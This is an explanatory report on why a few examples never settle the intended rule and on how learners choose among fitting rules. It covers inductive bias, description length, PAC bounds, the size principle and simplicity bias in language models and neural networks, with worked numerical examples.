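# Generalising from few examples: how learning systems choose among rules that fit, and why users reject the choice

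## Why a few examples never settle the rule

Generalising from examples means using a limited set of cases with known answers to find a rule that also gives answers for new cases. People do this all the time, and so do many computer systems, such as spam filters, spreadsheet tools that complete a column after the user has typed the first few cells, and language models that pick up a task from a few worked examples. More than one rule always fits the examples. The learning system (the learner, for short) has to choose one, and the person who supplied the examples may find that it chose the wrong one.

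Examples take several forms. A labelled example is an input with its right answer. A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task, such as a driver's route across a town. Some learners instead make their own attempts, which a reward function scores by assigning a number to each situation or action. The learner tries to maximise that score. Some systems infer the reward function from demonstrations. The ambiguity is the same in every form, but labelled examples show it most clearly.

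Throughout, a fit is a rule that gives the right answer on every example supplied. The intended rule is the one the user had in mind when giving the examples.

### Three names and four rules

Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, describes a task in which one spreadsheet column holds long names and the next holds their abbreviations. "International Business Machines" becomes IBM, "Principles Of Programming Languages" becomes POPL, and "International Conference on Software Engineering" becomes ICSE. Suppose a user types these three abbreviations and leaves the rest to the software, and some of the remaining names are single words. Her intended rule is to take the capital letters of any name with two or more words and copy a one-word name unchanged.

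At least three other kinds of rule fit her rows just as well.

- A lookup rule lists the given examples with their answers and has nothing useful to offer on new cases. Here it would be: for each of these three names write the abbreviation the user typed, and otherwise leave the cell blank. A rule of this kind is available for any set of examples, provided the same input never appears with two different answers.
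- A proxy rule relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the examples. One such rule is: take the first letter of every word except "on". In the three rows "on" is the only word that starts with a small letter, so skipping that one word and skipping all uncapitalised words come to the same thing.
- An over-broad rule extends the behaviour in the examples to cases where the user does not want it. One is: take every capital letter in the cell, whatever the cell holds.

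The table adds two new names, the first from a similar task in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012).

| Rule | "Foundations of Software Engineering" | "YouTube" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | (blank) | (blank) |
| Proxy | FoSE | Y |
| Over-broad | FSE | YT |
| Intended | FSE | YouTube |

The first new name exposes the lookup rule and the proxy rule, but the over-broad rule gets it right. On "YouTube" all four part.

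The over-broad rule in the table is the same program that Gulwani gives as the solution to his version of the task, where the stated goal is to extract all the uppercase letters. It is over-broad here because of what the user wants for one-word names, which her three rows don't show. Whether a rule is over-broad therefore depends on what a particular user wants, and nobody could tell from the program and the examples alone.

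Real tools have far more than four candidates to choose from. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues give 10<sup>30</sup> as an example of how many programs can agree with a user's examples in a spreadsheet tool. The number grows so fast because a program can produce each piece of the output in many ways, and the number of options for each piece is multiplied by the number for every other piece. To pull "706" out of "425-706-7709", for instance, a program can take the second number, the second-to-last run of letters and digits, or the text between the first hyphen and the last.

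### Counting the fits

When a problem is small enough, we can count the possible rules exactly. For example, a filter might mark each email as urgent or not urgent using four yes/no features: whether the sender is a colleague, whether there is an attachment, whether the text mentions a date, and whether the email arrived on a working day. Four features give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible kinds of email. A rule must label each kind urgent or not urgent, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible rules.

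Now the user labels five emails, each of a different kind. These fix five of the sixteen answers and leave the other eleven open, so 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 rules fit her labels.

For each of the eleven kinds of email she has not labelled, every fit has a twin that gives the opposite answer on that kind and the same answer on all the others. The twin is also a fit, because the examples do not include that kind. The 2,048 fits therefore form 1,024 pairs, and exactly half of the fits give yes for that kind. This is true whatever the five labels were.

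Each further label halves the number of rules that fit. After fifteen labels, two rules remain, and they differ only on the one kind of email not yet labelled. The sixteenth label settles the rule but leaves nothing to predict. With twenty features there are 1,048,576 inputs, and a thousand labels only reduce the number of rules that fit from 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> to 2<sup>1,047,576</sup>.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit in the general case. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* labelled inputs, *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions fit, and on any unseen input exactly *k*<sup>*n*−*m*−1</sup> of them give each possible answer. Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and answers. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people will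 guess that 0 goes to 0, on the rule that every number goes to itself. But the rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, split equally among the nineteen possible answers for 0. The second rule looks contrived, and a sensible person would reject it, but nothing in the three observations counts against it.

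### Where the preference comes from

The count illustrates the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a version for error on inputs outside the training set. *Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, explains the point with little formalism. Given any two predictors, each does better than the other on unseen inputs for the same number of functions that agree with the evidence, even if one of the predictors guesses at random.

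In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue that the theorems do not prove learning impossible, though some writers have read them nearly that way. Their example is a breakfast eater who predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. There are eight kinds of bowl, and he has tried six. The other two can turn out in four ways. Whatever he predicts, he will be right about both in one of the four, right about only one in two, and wrong about both in one. His average error is one half if the four ways get equal weight. They object that nobody has given a reason for the equal weighting, and that adopting it in effect assumes from the start that learning cannot work.

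A weaker claim survives their criticism: a procedure that draws a conclusion from data alone must have an inductive bias. The counting argument is enough to establish this. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples equally well. Gordon and desJardins trace the idea to a 1980 definition by Mitchell, which covers any basis for choosing a generalisation other than its agreement with the examples. They distinguish representational bias (roughly, which rules the learner can express at all) from procedural bias (how it searches among them).

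Representational bias is easily mistaken for evidence. Suppose the email filter can express only rules that look at a single feature, plus the two constant rules "always urgent" and "never urgent". That leaves ten rules instead of 65,536, and five labels will often cut the ten down to one. The restriction eliminated nearly all the candidates, even though the examples seem to have settled the rule. If the intended rule was not among the ten, the learner could never have found it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take such a restriction as an input alongside the data. The preference then comes from the person who set up the algorithm, but here it counts as part of the learner.

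Bayesian statistics writes the preference down as numbers. A prior is the weight the learner gives to each rule before it sees the examples. The likelihood of a rule is the probability of the observed examples if that rule were the true one. After the examples arrive, the weight of each rule is proportional to the product of the two:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

If the user never mislabels, and if her choice of which emails to label has nothing to do with the rule, then every fit has the same likelihood and every other rule has likelihood zero. The examples remove the rules that fail on them and leave the ratios among the fits exactly as the prior had them. (A learner can break the tie by supposing that the user picked her examples in order to be informative. That supposition is again something the learner brings along.)

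With an equal prior over all 65,536 rules, the probability that an unlabelled email is urgent stays at 50%. Suppose instead that the learner gives 1% of the weight to the rule "urgent if the sender is a colleague" and spreads the other 99% evenly. If the favoured rule is among the 2,048 that fit the five labels, its weight rises to about 24%, because the labels have eliminated most of the other rules. The probability that an unlabelled email from a colleague is urgent then rises from 50% to about 62%. The labels changed this prediction substantially, but only because the prior already favoured one rule.

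Many learners pick up their bias from earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because learning which rules tend to turn up is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies. They imagine a population of creatures, each wired from birth to compute some function, and a daily test that kills every creature that gives the wrong answer. After three days, all the survivors are right on three inputs. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, their survival rate on a new input on the fourth day is no better than chance. Selection can only amplify a preference that was there at the beginning.

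Preferring the simplest rule that fits the examples is also a bias. Simplicity, which many systems measure as description length, depends on the language used to describe the rules. *Limitations* gives a case where re-encoding three yes/no variables turns a one-variable rule into a complicated one and reduces a complicated rule to a single variable.

### What it takes to reject a rule

All four spreadsheet rules fit all three of the user's rows, so when she rejects one, she knows something the examples left out. She can check a rule against that knowledge by running it on other rows and looking at the results, or by reading the rule itself. Gulwani and colleagues include both methods in their account of how people work with such tools.

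Gulwani reports an exchange from an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract phone numbers from messy product rows and gave a human expert a few similar examples. The expert sent a program that took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket. The user ran it on her spreadsheet, found a row where it failed, and reported back. The second program looked for the first hyphen and took three characters before it and eight after. It failed on a row that contained the name GEDA-MARY. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and the user was satisfied.

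Other programs could have satisfied her as well as the third did. Gulwani notes that the expert could just as well have required digits where the pattern allowed any character, or even required every number to begin with 865. These programs may all give the same output on the rows in her spreadsheet, so she had no reason to reject any of them. A later row with a different area code would have given her a reason to reject the program that required 865.

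Checking outputs also takes attention. Mayer and colleagues quote John Walkenbach, an author of Excel textbooks, who warned that Excel's fill-from-examples feature can produce exceptions that users will miss unless they examine the results very carefully. Users who read the rule itself would catch a lookup rule before any new case turned up, but only if the rule were readable. When Microsoft let users of a related data-extraction tool see the program the tool had chosen, one of the expert users Microsoft had recognised complained that he could not understand it.

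Machine-learning developers routinely run the first kind of check. They keep back some cases with known answers, called held-out cases, and use them afterwards to test which rule the learner has adopted. This test is useful, but it cannot replace a bias. Suppose the email learner picks at random among the rules that fit, and the developer holds back four more kinds of email and discards every rule that gets any of them wrong. One in sixteen of the fitting rules will pass. These are the 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 rules that agree with all nine labels, and they again split exactly in half on each of the seven remaining kinds. Passing the test counts in favour of a rule only for someone who already thought it more credible than its rivals.

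### Few examples and narrow examples

Even a large number of examples can cover very little. Suppose the user labels ten thousand emails, all sent by colleagues on working days. Two of the four features never vary, so the emails belong to just four kinds. The other twelve kinds remain open, which leaves 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 rules that fit, twice as many as remained after five emails of five different kinds.

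Testing on held-out cases won't reveal the problem if the developer draws them from the same ten thousand, because all 4,096 fits will get every one right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out cases from the training domain. If the procedure selects only on that performance, its choice among these predictors is arbitrary, and they can behave very differently outside that domain. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly defines the degree of underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions outside the training domain.

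D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a second problem that also comes from narrow data. In an underspecified case, the intended rule and the proxy rule perform equally well on the training domain, whereas in the second problem the proxy performs better. Suppose the user had put a red flag on each email she had already judged urgent before handing over the collection, and that some of her judgements rested on phone calls that left no trace in the text. A rule based on the flag would then outperform any rule based on the text, both on the training emails and on held-out emails from the same collection, but it would fail on new mail, which arrives without flags. More emails from that collection would only strengthen the evidence for the flag rule. In an underspecified case, more emails from the collection would not separate the two rules, but even a single email from a stranger or from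 a Sunday would help.

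## Simplicity penalties, and when a list still wins

Some learning systems have an explicit inductive bias in the form of a simplicity penalty, a term in the learner's score that grows with the length or complexity of the rule. The idea goes back to Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simplest of several adequate explanations. With enough examples, the penalty favours a general rule over a lookup rule, because a list grows with every example and a general rule does not. When there are only a few examples, however, the list is often shorter than the general rule, so the penalty favours the list.

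### The cost of a rule in bits

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, turns the penalty into a number. Picture a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs, while only the sender has the answers. The sender transmits a rule, followed by whatever else the receiver needs to recover the answers exactly. The learner adopts the rule *h* that makes the whole message shortest:

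L(h) + L(D | h)

L(h) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and L(D | h) is the number needed to state the answers *D* to someone who already has the rule. L(D | h) is zero if the rule fits all the answers; otherwise, it is the number of bits needed to correct the rule's mistakes.

The score has a Bayesian reading. An efficient code uses −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits for an item of probability *p*, so unlikely items get long descriptions. If L(h) is −log<sub>2</sub> P(h) and L(D | h) is −log<sub>2</sub> P(D | h), the rule with the shortest message is the one with the largest product of prior and likelihood. Each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior weight. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, use the same score, with L(h) as the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They point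 out that nobody can compute this quantity in practice, so working systems use a substitute such as the size of a network's weights. They also limit their claim that the two-part message is optimal to sufficiently large datasets.

Suppose the intended rule takes 40 bits to describe and the answers are yes or no. Listing the answers without a rule takes one bit each, so five answers take 5 bits. The list and the rule are the same length at forty examples, and the rule is shorter only after that. With longer answers, the rule becomes shorter after fewer examples. If each answer takes 8 bits, about one character of text, the rule is shorter from the sixth example, when the list reaches 48 bits. If the receiver doesn't know the order of the inputs, the list must also name each input. At 10 bits per input, each entry takes 18 bits, and the rule is shorter from the third example, when the list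 reaches 54 bits.

So with sparse data, a simplicity penalty can favour the lookup rule without any error in the arithmetic. There are about a trillion 40-bit rule descriptions. If each yes/no label eliminates half of those remaining, about 34 billion still fit after five labels, so a learner that picked one would be guessing.

The spreadsheet user from the start of this report needs fewer examples because each of her answers carries more information. IBM, POPL and ICSE have eleven capital letters in total, which take about 52 bits to list at 4.7 bits per letter, so three rows are enough to justify a 40-bit rule. Three yes/no labels take only three bits to list and can justify almost nothing. The email filter needs few labels for a different reason. Its favoured rule, "urgent if the sender is a colleague", started with 1% of the weight, which is a penalty of only 6.6 bits. The rule passes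 half of the weight at the seventh label that agrees with it.

A rule that does not fit all the examples can even score better than one that does. For example, suppose a 12-bit rule gets two of thirty yes/no examples wrong. The sender needs about 5 bits to give the number of corrections and about 9 to identify which of the 435 possible pairs of examples to correct. With the rule itself, the total is about 26 bits, compared with 30 for the bare list and 40 for the intended rule. This tolerance helps when some labels are mistaken, but if the user never mislabels, the learner treats two correct labels as errors.

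### How many examples a guarantee takes

Short rules come with a guarantee if there are enough examples. This guarantee is part of the "probably approximately correct" framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, and its derivation is only a few lines long.

Fix a finite set *H* of rules before any examples arrive, and draw *N* examples independently from the same source as the future cases. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of those cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all *N* right with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εN</sup>. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most |H| e<sup>−εN</sup>. To keep that chance down to δ, the learner needs

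N ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For rules of 40 bits, |H| is 2<sup>40</sup> and ln|H| is about 27.7. Suppose the user wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that the rule the learner chooses is wrong on at most 10% of cases (ε = 0.1). Then ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and *N* must be at least 308.

With a hundred examples, the same calculation limits the error only to 31%. With ten, the limit is above 100% and therefore rules nothing out. At least 62 examples are needed to show by this formula that a yes/no rule does better than a coin toss, or 45 if one keeps (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup> instead of the exponential approximation. A rule that fits five examples may still be right, but the bound is no reason to believe it. Bounds of this type are pessimistic, and Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, notes that they tend to be weak compared with the errors measured in experiments.

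The guarantee covers every rule in *H* that fits the examples, however odd. Simplicity matters only because short descriptions are few. A trillion contrived rules, fixed before seeing the examples, would get the same guarantee from 308 examples. If *H* instead contains every lookup table for the email filter's twenty features, the formula requires about 7.3 million examples, though only 1,048,576 different inputs exist. The 10% error limit applies only to cases from the same source as the examples.

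### Why narrow rules gain from each example

So far the rules that fit have all had the same likelihood, because the user chose the inputs without regard to the rule. Often, though, users choose inputs because they fit the rule. Someone who wants a program to learn a set of numbers may name a few members, say 2, 8, 16 and 64. If she drew them at random from the intended set, these four are more probable under a small set that contains them all than under a large one, because each member of a small set is more likely to be drawn. Joshua Tenenbaum called this the size principle in his 1999 doctoral thesis on concept learning. In Muggleton's statement of it, a set of a given size assigns *m* examples the probability (1/size)<sup>m</sup>.

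| Candidate set | Size | Probability of the four examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even numbers up to 100 | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| The bare list 2, 8, 16, 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

Four examples are enough to favour the powers of two over the even numbers by (50/6)<sup>4</sup>, about 4,800 to 1, which agrees with what most people would say. But the same calculation favours the bare list of examples over the powers of two by (6/4)<sup>4</sup>, about 5 to 1. No set that contains the examples can be smaller than the list, so no rule can have a higher likelihood than the list.

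The prior has to reverse this. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 100. Suppose the learner gives "the powers of two from 2 to 64" the same weight as all four-number lists combined, and divides the lists' weight evenly among them. The list 2, 8, 16, 64 then starts with almost four million times less weight than the powers of two. Its 5 to 1 advantage in likelihood reduces that gap, but the powers of two still end up ahead by about 775,000 to 1.

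More examples can undo the reversal. If the user keeps drawing numbers and only ever produces the same four, each draw multiplies the odds in favour of the list by 1.5, and at the thirty-eighth draw the list overtakes the powers of two. This is reasonable, since under the powers of two 4 and 32 should have turned up long before. In Muggleton's general form, the score to minimise is the size of the hypothesis (the negative logarithm of its prior) plus *m* times the logarithm of its generality, where *m* is the number of examples and generality is the probability that a randomly chosen case satisfies the hypothesis. The size term is fixed, while the generality term is added again with every example and eventually outweighs it.

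The score avoids an older negative result. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that for many infinite classes of formal languages, no learner that sees only positive examples is guaranteed to settle on the right language. However many sentences the learner has seen, they fit both the language of all possible sequences and the language of exactly those sentences. Gold's learner works through the hypotheses in a fixed order, whereas a score that weighs size against generality changes the order as examples come in.

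Nothing in the numbers required the learner to count the powers of two as one rule and the lists as four million. There are over a billion ways to choose six numbers from 1 to 100, and the powers of two are one of them. A learner that gave equal weight to every set of numbers would choose the bare list. The powers of two have an advantage because they have a short name in a language that somebody had to choose.

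### Short in which language?

The standard reply to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of an object differ in length by at most a constant that depends on the languages but not on the object, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2021), in *Think Big, Teach Small*, cite the theorem and add that the constants may be very large. An interpreter of a few thousand bits makes little difference when there are a million examples, but it can determine which rule counts as simplest when there are only five yes/no labels, which carry 5 bits in total.

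It is easy to build a language that gives a contrived rule the shortest program. One such rule is the polynomial that agreed with "every number goes to itself" on 4, 8 and 11. We can start from any ordinary programming language, let the single bit 0 stand for the polynomial, and put a 1 in front of every other program. The polynomial's program is then one bit long, and every other program is one bit longer than before. The new language still satisfies the invariance theorem, but a learner that uses it predicts that the number 0 goes to 9.

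Real programming languages have quirks too. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues used P3, a language of seven instructions that reads and writes strings of 0s and 1s. Copying the input takes four instructions in P3. It also takes four to print 00 if the input is empty, 011 if it starts with 0, and 1 if it starts with 1. Most people would call the copying rule far simpler, but a penalty on program length is the same for both.

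The size of the vocabulary also affects whether a rule is shorter than a list. Muggleton discusses a puzzle in which "alice" is to "ECILA" as "bert" is to something. People answer "TREB", because they see reversal and capital letters, whereas a lookup list would give "ECILA" again. Muggleton cites an estimate that adults know between 10,000 and 42,000 words. Picking out "reverse" and "uppercase" takes about 31 bits if all 42,000 words are equally likely, and nearly 27 bits with 10,000, while spelling out "ECILA" takes about 24. The list is therefore shorter for one example, and the rule becomes shorter only when the second pair is added. If a learner could name both operations from a library of 62 entries, the rule would take 12 bits and be shorter from the first example.

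Muggleton's program DeepLog has a library of 62 primitive operations, built up while he worked on 57 problems. Given only the example of alice becoming ECILA, it found a general program in under a second. It first searched for a shortest sequence of primitives that turns the input into the output, and found one of seventeen steps, in which the same three operations recur for each of the five letters. A program that replays those steps takes sixteen clauses and works only for five-letter words. Replacing the repeated steps with a loop cuts the program to five clauses and makes it work for words of any length. One example was enough here because it repeated the same operations five times and because the library suited the task.

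Muggleton also gives an error bound for this case, which implies an expected accuracy above 99.94%. This accuracy is measured over randomly chosen pairs of strings, and only about 1 in 7,740 of those pairs satisfies the reversal rule. A lookup list that accepted only alice–ECILA would be wrong just on the other true pairs, so it would score above 99.98%. The bound therefore doesn't distinguish the loop from the list, and the loop is preferred because of its size.

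Even in a sensible language, the shortest fit can miss a regularity that holds across a whole family of tasks. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues imagine tasks whose outputs always contain an odd number of 1s. A learner sees 1 go to 1, 100 to 100 and 0111 to 0111, and concludes that the rule is to copy the input. Copying cannot be right, since it would send 11 to 11, which has an even number of 1s. Only a learner with experience of other tasks in the family could know this. (Reward inference has its own version of the trouble, since simplicity alone cannot separate a person's preferences from her irrationality.)

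### Preferring the weakest fit

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues for choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the known cases instead of penalising length. In his formalism, a hypothesis is a set of statements about the world, and its extension contains every fuller description that includes those statements. Its weakness is the number of descriptions in its extension, so a weak hypothesis rules out little. Bennett stresses that the weakest hypothesis need not be the shortest, since "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out nearly everything, while a long sentence can assert nothing.

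His proof assumes that all tasks in the language are equally probable. Each additional decision that a hypothesis permits outside the known cases doubles the number of sets of correct decisions it fully contains, so the weakest hypothesis that fits the known cases covers the most tasks. The assumption of equal probability resembles the equal weighting that Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to.

The counting step also looks doubtful. It counts a hypothesis as successful on a task if it permits all the correct decisions. Bennett's own definition is stricter and requires the permitted decisions to be exactly the correct ones in the situations the task covers. Under that definition, each hypothesis, weak or strong, matches exactly one possible set of correct decisions for any enlarged set of situations. All the hypotheses that fit the examples therefore tie, as they did in the count of email rules.

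Given 2, 8, 16 and 64 and no counterexamples, a preference for the weakest rule that fits selects "any number at all", the over-broad extreme that the size principle was meant to exclude. If the language can express the lookup rule "these answers for these inputs, and anything whatever elsewhere", no rule that fits is weaker. The preference can be useful only in a vocabulary that leaves such rules out, and Bennett does make his results relative to a chosen vocabulary.

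Bennett's experiments are more encouraging. The tasks were binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input and four of output. Each operation therefore has sixteen correct eight-bit strings. The learner saw some of these and had to fill in one missing bit in each of the sixteen. Bennett compared the weakest hypothesis that fit the examples with the shortest one that did, and recorded how often each got the whole task right over 75 to 256 trials per setting.

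| Strings seen, of 16 | Addition: weakest | Addition: shortest | Multiplication: weakest | Multiplication: shortest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Bennett reports that the weakest hypothesis generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. The factor of 5 comes from rates of 5% and 1%, where both methods nearly always failed, and the factor of 1.1 is well within the margin of error. The clearest gains came with fourteen strings out of sixteen, when little was left to generalise to. Bennett also reports the average share of correct strings that each hypothesis recovered. Weakness scored higher on this measure too, with 75% against 48% for addition with six strings, but the measure ignores wrong strings, so a hypothesis that permitted everything would score 100%.

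The results show that the shortest hypothesis in a given language can be a poor choice, and that another measure computed from the same examples can select a better one. But they cover only two small arithmetic tasks in one vocabulary, with length counted in that vocabulary's own units. They are too limited to support a general preference for weak rules, particularly for a user who has reason to fear overly broad ones.

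### Teaching a learner that prefers short programs

A teacher who knows that the learner always takes the shortest fitting program need only choose examples that exclude the rival rules shorter than the intended one. In 2019, Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defined the teaching size of a concept as the number of bits in the smallest set of examples from which the learner returns the right program. They call this set the witness set. For the odd P3 rule above, the single example that 0 goes to 011 is enough. Witness sets often take fewer bits than the programs they teach.

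Jaimovitch-López and colleagues used witness sets in 2021 to test whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, had picked up a preference for simple rules from its training text. A model that ranked rules as P3 does would need only the witness set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, the older GPT-2, two program-induction systems and thirty volunteers on eight concepts, whose programs were one to eight instructions long. For each concept, each learner answered five test questions after seeing the witness set of one to three examples, again after two more examples, and again after another three.

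A larger run with 300 concepts and no human participants gave more stable results. Given only the witness sets, the largest GPT-3 model answered 37% of the questions correctly for programs of one or two instructions and 10% for programs of seven or eight. With all five additional examples, it answered 75% and 22% correctly. Always giving the most common answer in the examples scored below 7%. The witness set was rarely enough for any learner, including the volunteers in the smaller run, so none of them ranked rules exactly as P3 does.

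These results fit a preference for simplicity, but accuracy would also fall with program length if GPT-3 were merely worse at carrying out longer procedures. A side experiment with loops gives some support to the second explanation. The model learned to copy a string but failed to learn to double each character, and it reversed strings correctly in at most 20% of tests. Another comparison was between witness sets and random examples of equal total size. The witness sets did better for the shortest programs (33% to 18%), but the random examples did better for the longest (16% to 5%). The paper attributes much of the random examples' advantage there to test answers that repeated answers in those examples.

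Notation also affected accuracy. When the experimenters wrote "Apple" and "Banana" in place of 0 and 1, accuracy after the witness set fell from 80% to 12.5% on the two simplest concepts, but accuracy with all the examples shown rose from 47% to 100% on the next two. Each figure rests on ten questions or fewer. The underlying rule was the same in both notations, so a penalty on the length of its program would not have changed.

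### Where a prompted model gets its preference

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Later work explains how a simplicity penalty can arise there even though nobody wrote one into the training score. (Gradient training itself also favours simple functions.) Elmoznino and colleagues start from a way of sending the answers without sending a rule. Both sides run the same learner, which predicts each answer from the earlier ones, and the sender uses −log<sub>2</sub>&nbsp;<i>p</i> bits for each answer, where <i>p</i> is the probability the learner gave it. The total number of bits is the prequential code length. A complicated rule makes this total larger because the learner takes longer to start predicting well. If the learner gives the 40-bit rule its weight of 2<sup>−40</sup> and otherwise treats labels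 as coin tosses, the sender uses about one bit for each of the first forty labels and almost none afterwards.

Developers train language models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the loss they minimise is exactly this sum. Elmoznino and colleagues infer that such training rewards a model for fitting simple rules to its prompt. To check, they trained a second version of the same network to reproduce answers already in the prompt instead of predicting new ones. Both versions generalised equally well on long prompts, but on short ones the version that predicted new answers did better, and its fitted curves were simpler. However, the training makes the code short only on average over the tasks it includes. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, GPT-4 predicted worse than a baseline that just reported how often each answer had occurred in the prompt.

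Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, built tests in which a simple and a complex explanation both fit. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random sequences of symbols. In some sequences the next symbol depended only on the previous one, and in others on the previous three. The simple process is a special case of the complex one, so any sequence it produces also fits the complex explanation. Given such a sequence, the trained network still predicted from the previous symbol alone.

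Their Bayesian analysis traces the preference to a penalty of about ½ log *T* for each adjustable probability, where *T* is the length of the sequence. With an alphabet of three symbols, the simple process has 6 such probabilities and the complex one has 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalties are about 25 and 222 bits. Like the size principle, the penalty arises because a flexible class of processes spreads its probability over many possible sequences, leaving less for the one that occurred.

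The preference disappeared when Deora and colleagues trained a network only on the complex process. That network still used three symbols of context when given a simple sequence. So the network trained on the mixture had learned its prior from how common simple processes were in its training data, rather than starting with a general preference for simplicity.

They also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. All the examples in the prompt fit two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits", but the rules gave different answers to the final question. Across 50 prompts per setting, GPT-4's answers generally followed the first-bit rule. When the examples contradicted that rule, its answers moved towards the majority rule. In the ambiguous case, a user who wanted the majority rule would have got the first-bit rule as a proxy because it was simpler.

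Newer models do not reliably find the simplest explanation when they have to write one out. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models partial descriptions of invented family trees of concepts and observations to explain. The current version of the paper covers seven models, including GPT-5.4. In one illustration, which uses real animals, three hypotheses explain every observation: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. A rival answer also explains every observation but takes five hypotheses, because it lists rats and squirrels separately as mammals and adds a needless statement about cats. The quality score compares the average number of times each hypothesis is used to explain the observations with the same average for the intended set. The rival scores 0.67 instead of 1.

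All seven models scored above 80% when the tree was shallowest and only one hypothesis was missing. This held whether Sun and Saparov required the simplest hypothesis or accepted any that explained the observations. Accuracy dropped with deeper trees and several missing hypotheses, and the models often gave explanations that covered all the observations but weren't the simplest. Worked examples in the prompt and reinforcement learning on checkable problems helped only moderately.

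## Which fit gradient training settles on

Neural networks usually learn without an explicit score for simplicity. A network is a formula with from a few dozen to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training normally starts from random weights. The training program computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers depart from those in the examples. It then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly to lower it. Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step on small batches of examples until the loss is low.

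A large network can express nearly every rule that fits, including the lookup rule, and all perfect fits have the same loss. Yet trained networks often do well on held-out cases, whereas a rule chosen at random from those that fit would not. Their inductive bias therefore has to come from how weights translate into rules and, in a network that has already had some training, from what it learned before.

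### Most weight settings compute simple rules

Many settings of the weights compute the same rule. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) calls the correspondence between weight settings and the rules they compute the parameter-function map. Gradient descent adjusts weights, not rules, so it is more likely to settle on a rule that a large share of the settings compute.

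A single artificial neuron shows how unequal the shares can be. It takes two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, and answers yes if *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* is positive. Two such inputs allow sixteen possible rules. If we draw *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* independently from a standard normal distribution, the neuron gives the same answer to every input about 55% of the time, although only two of the sixteen rules are constant. "Yes only if both inputs are yes" comes up about 1.5% of the time, and "yes if exactly one input is yes" never does, because a single neuron cannot compute it. The shares don't follow simplicity exactly. "Yes only if both inputs are no" comes up 4.2% of the time, nearly three times as often as "yes only if both inputs are yes", although the two rules are equally simple.

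The 2018 paper uses a bound from algorithmic information theory, under which any bias in a map of this kind will favour simple outputs. The bound doesn't prove that there is a bias, so the evidence has to come from sampling. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) sampled the weights of a ten-layer network a hundred million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. Each rule took seven yes/no inputs, so it was a list of 128 answers, and there were 2<sup>128</sup> possible rules. The researchers measured a rule's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list.

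A rule's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. The number of rules doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and in a network with ordinary starting weights this cancelled the fall in probability. Such a network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity, whereas a rule picked at random from the full list is almost certainly complex. This is close to the prior behind a description-length penalty, so a rule again needs roughly one yes/no label per bit to become more probable than the more complex rules that fit.

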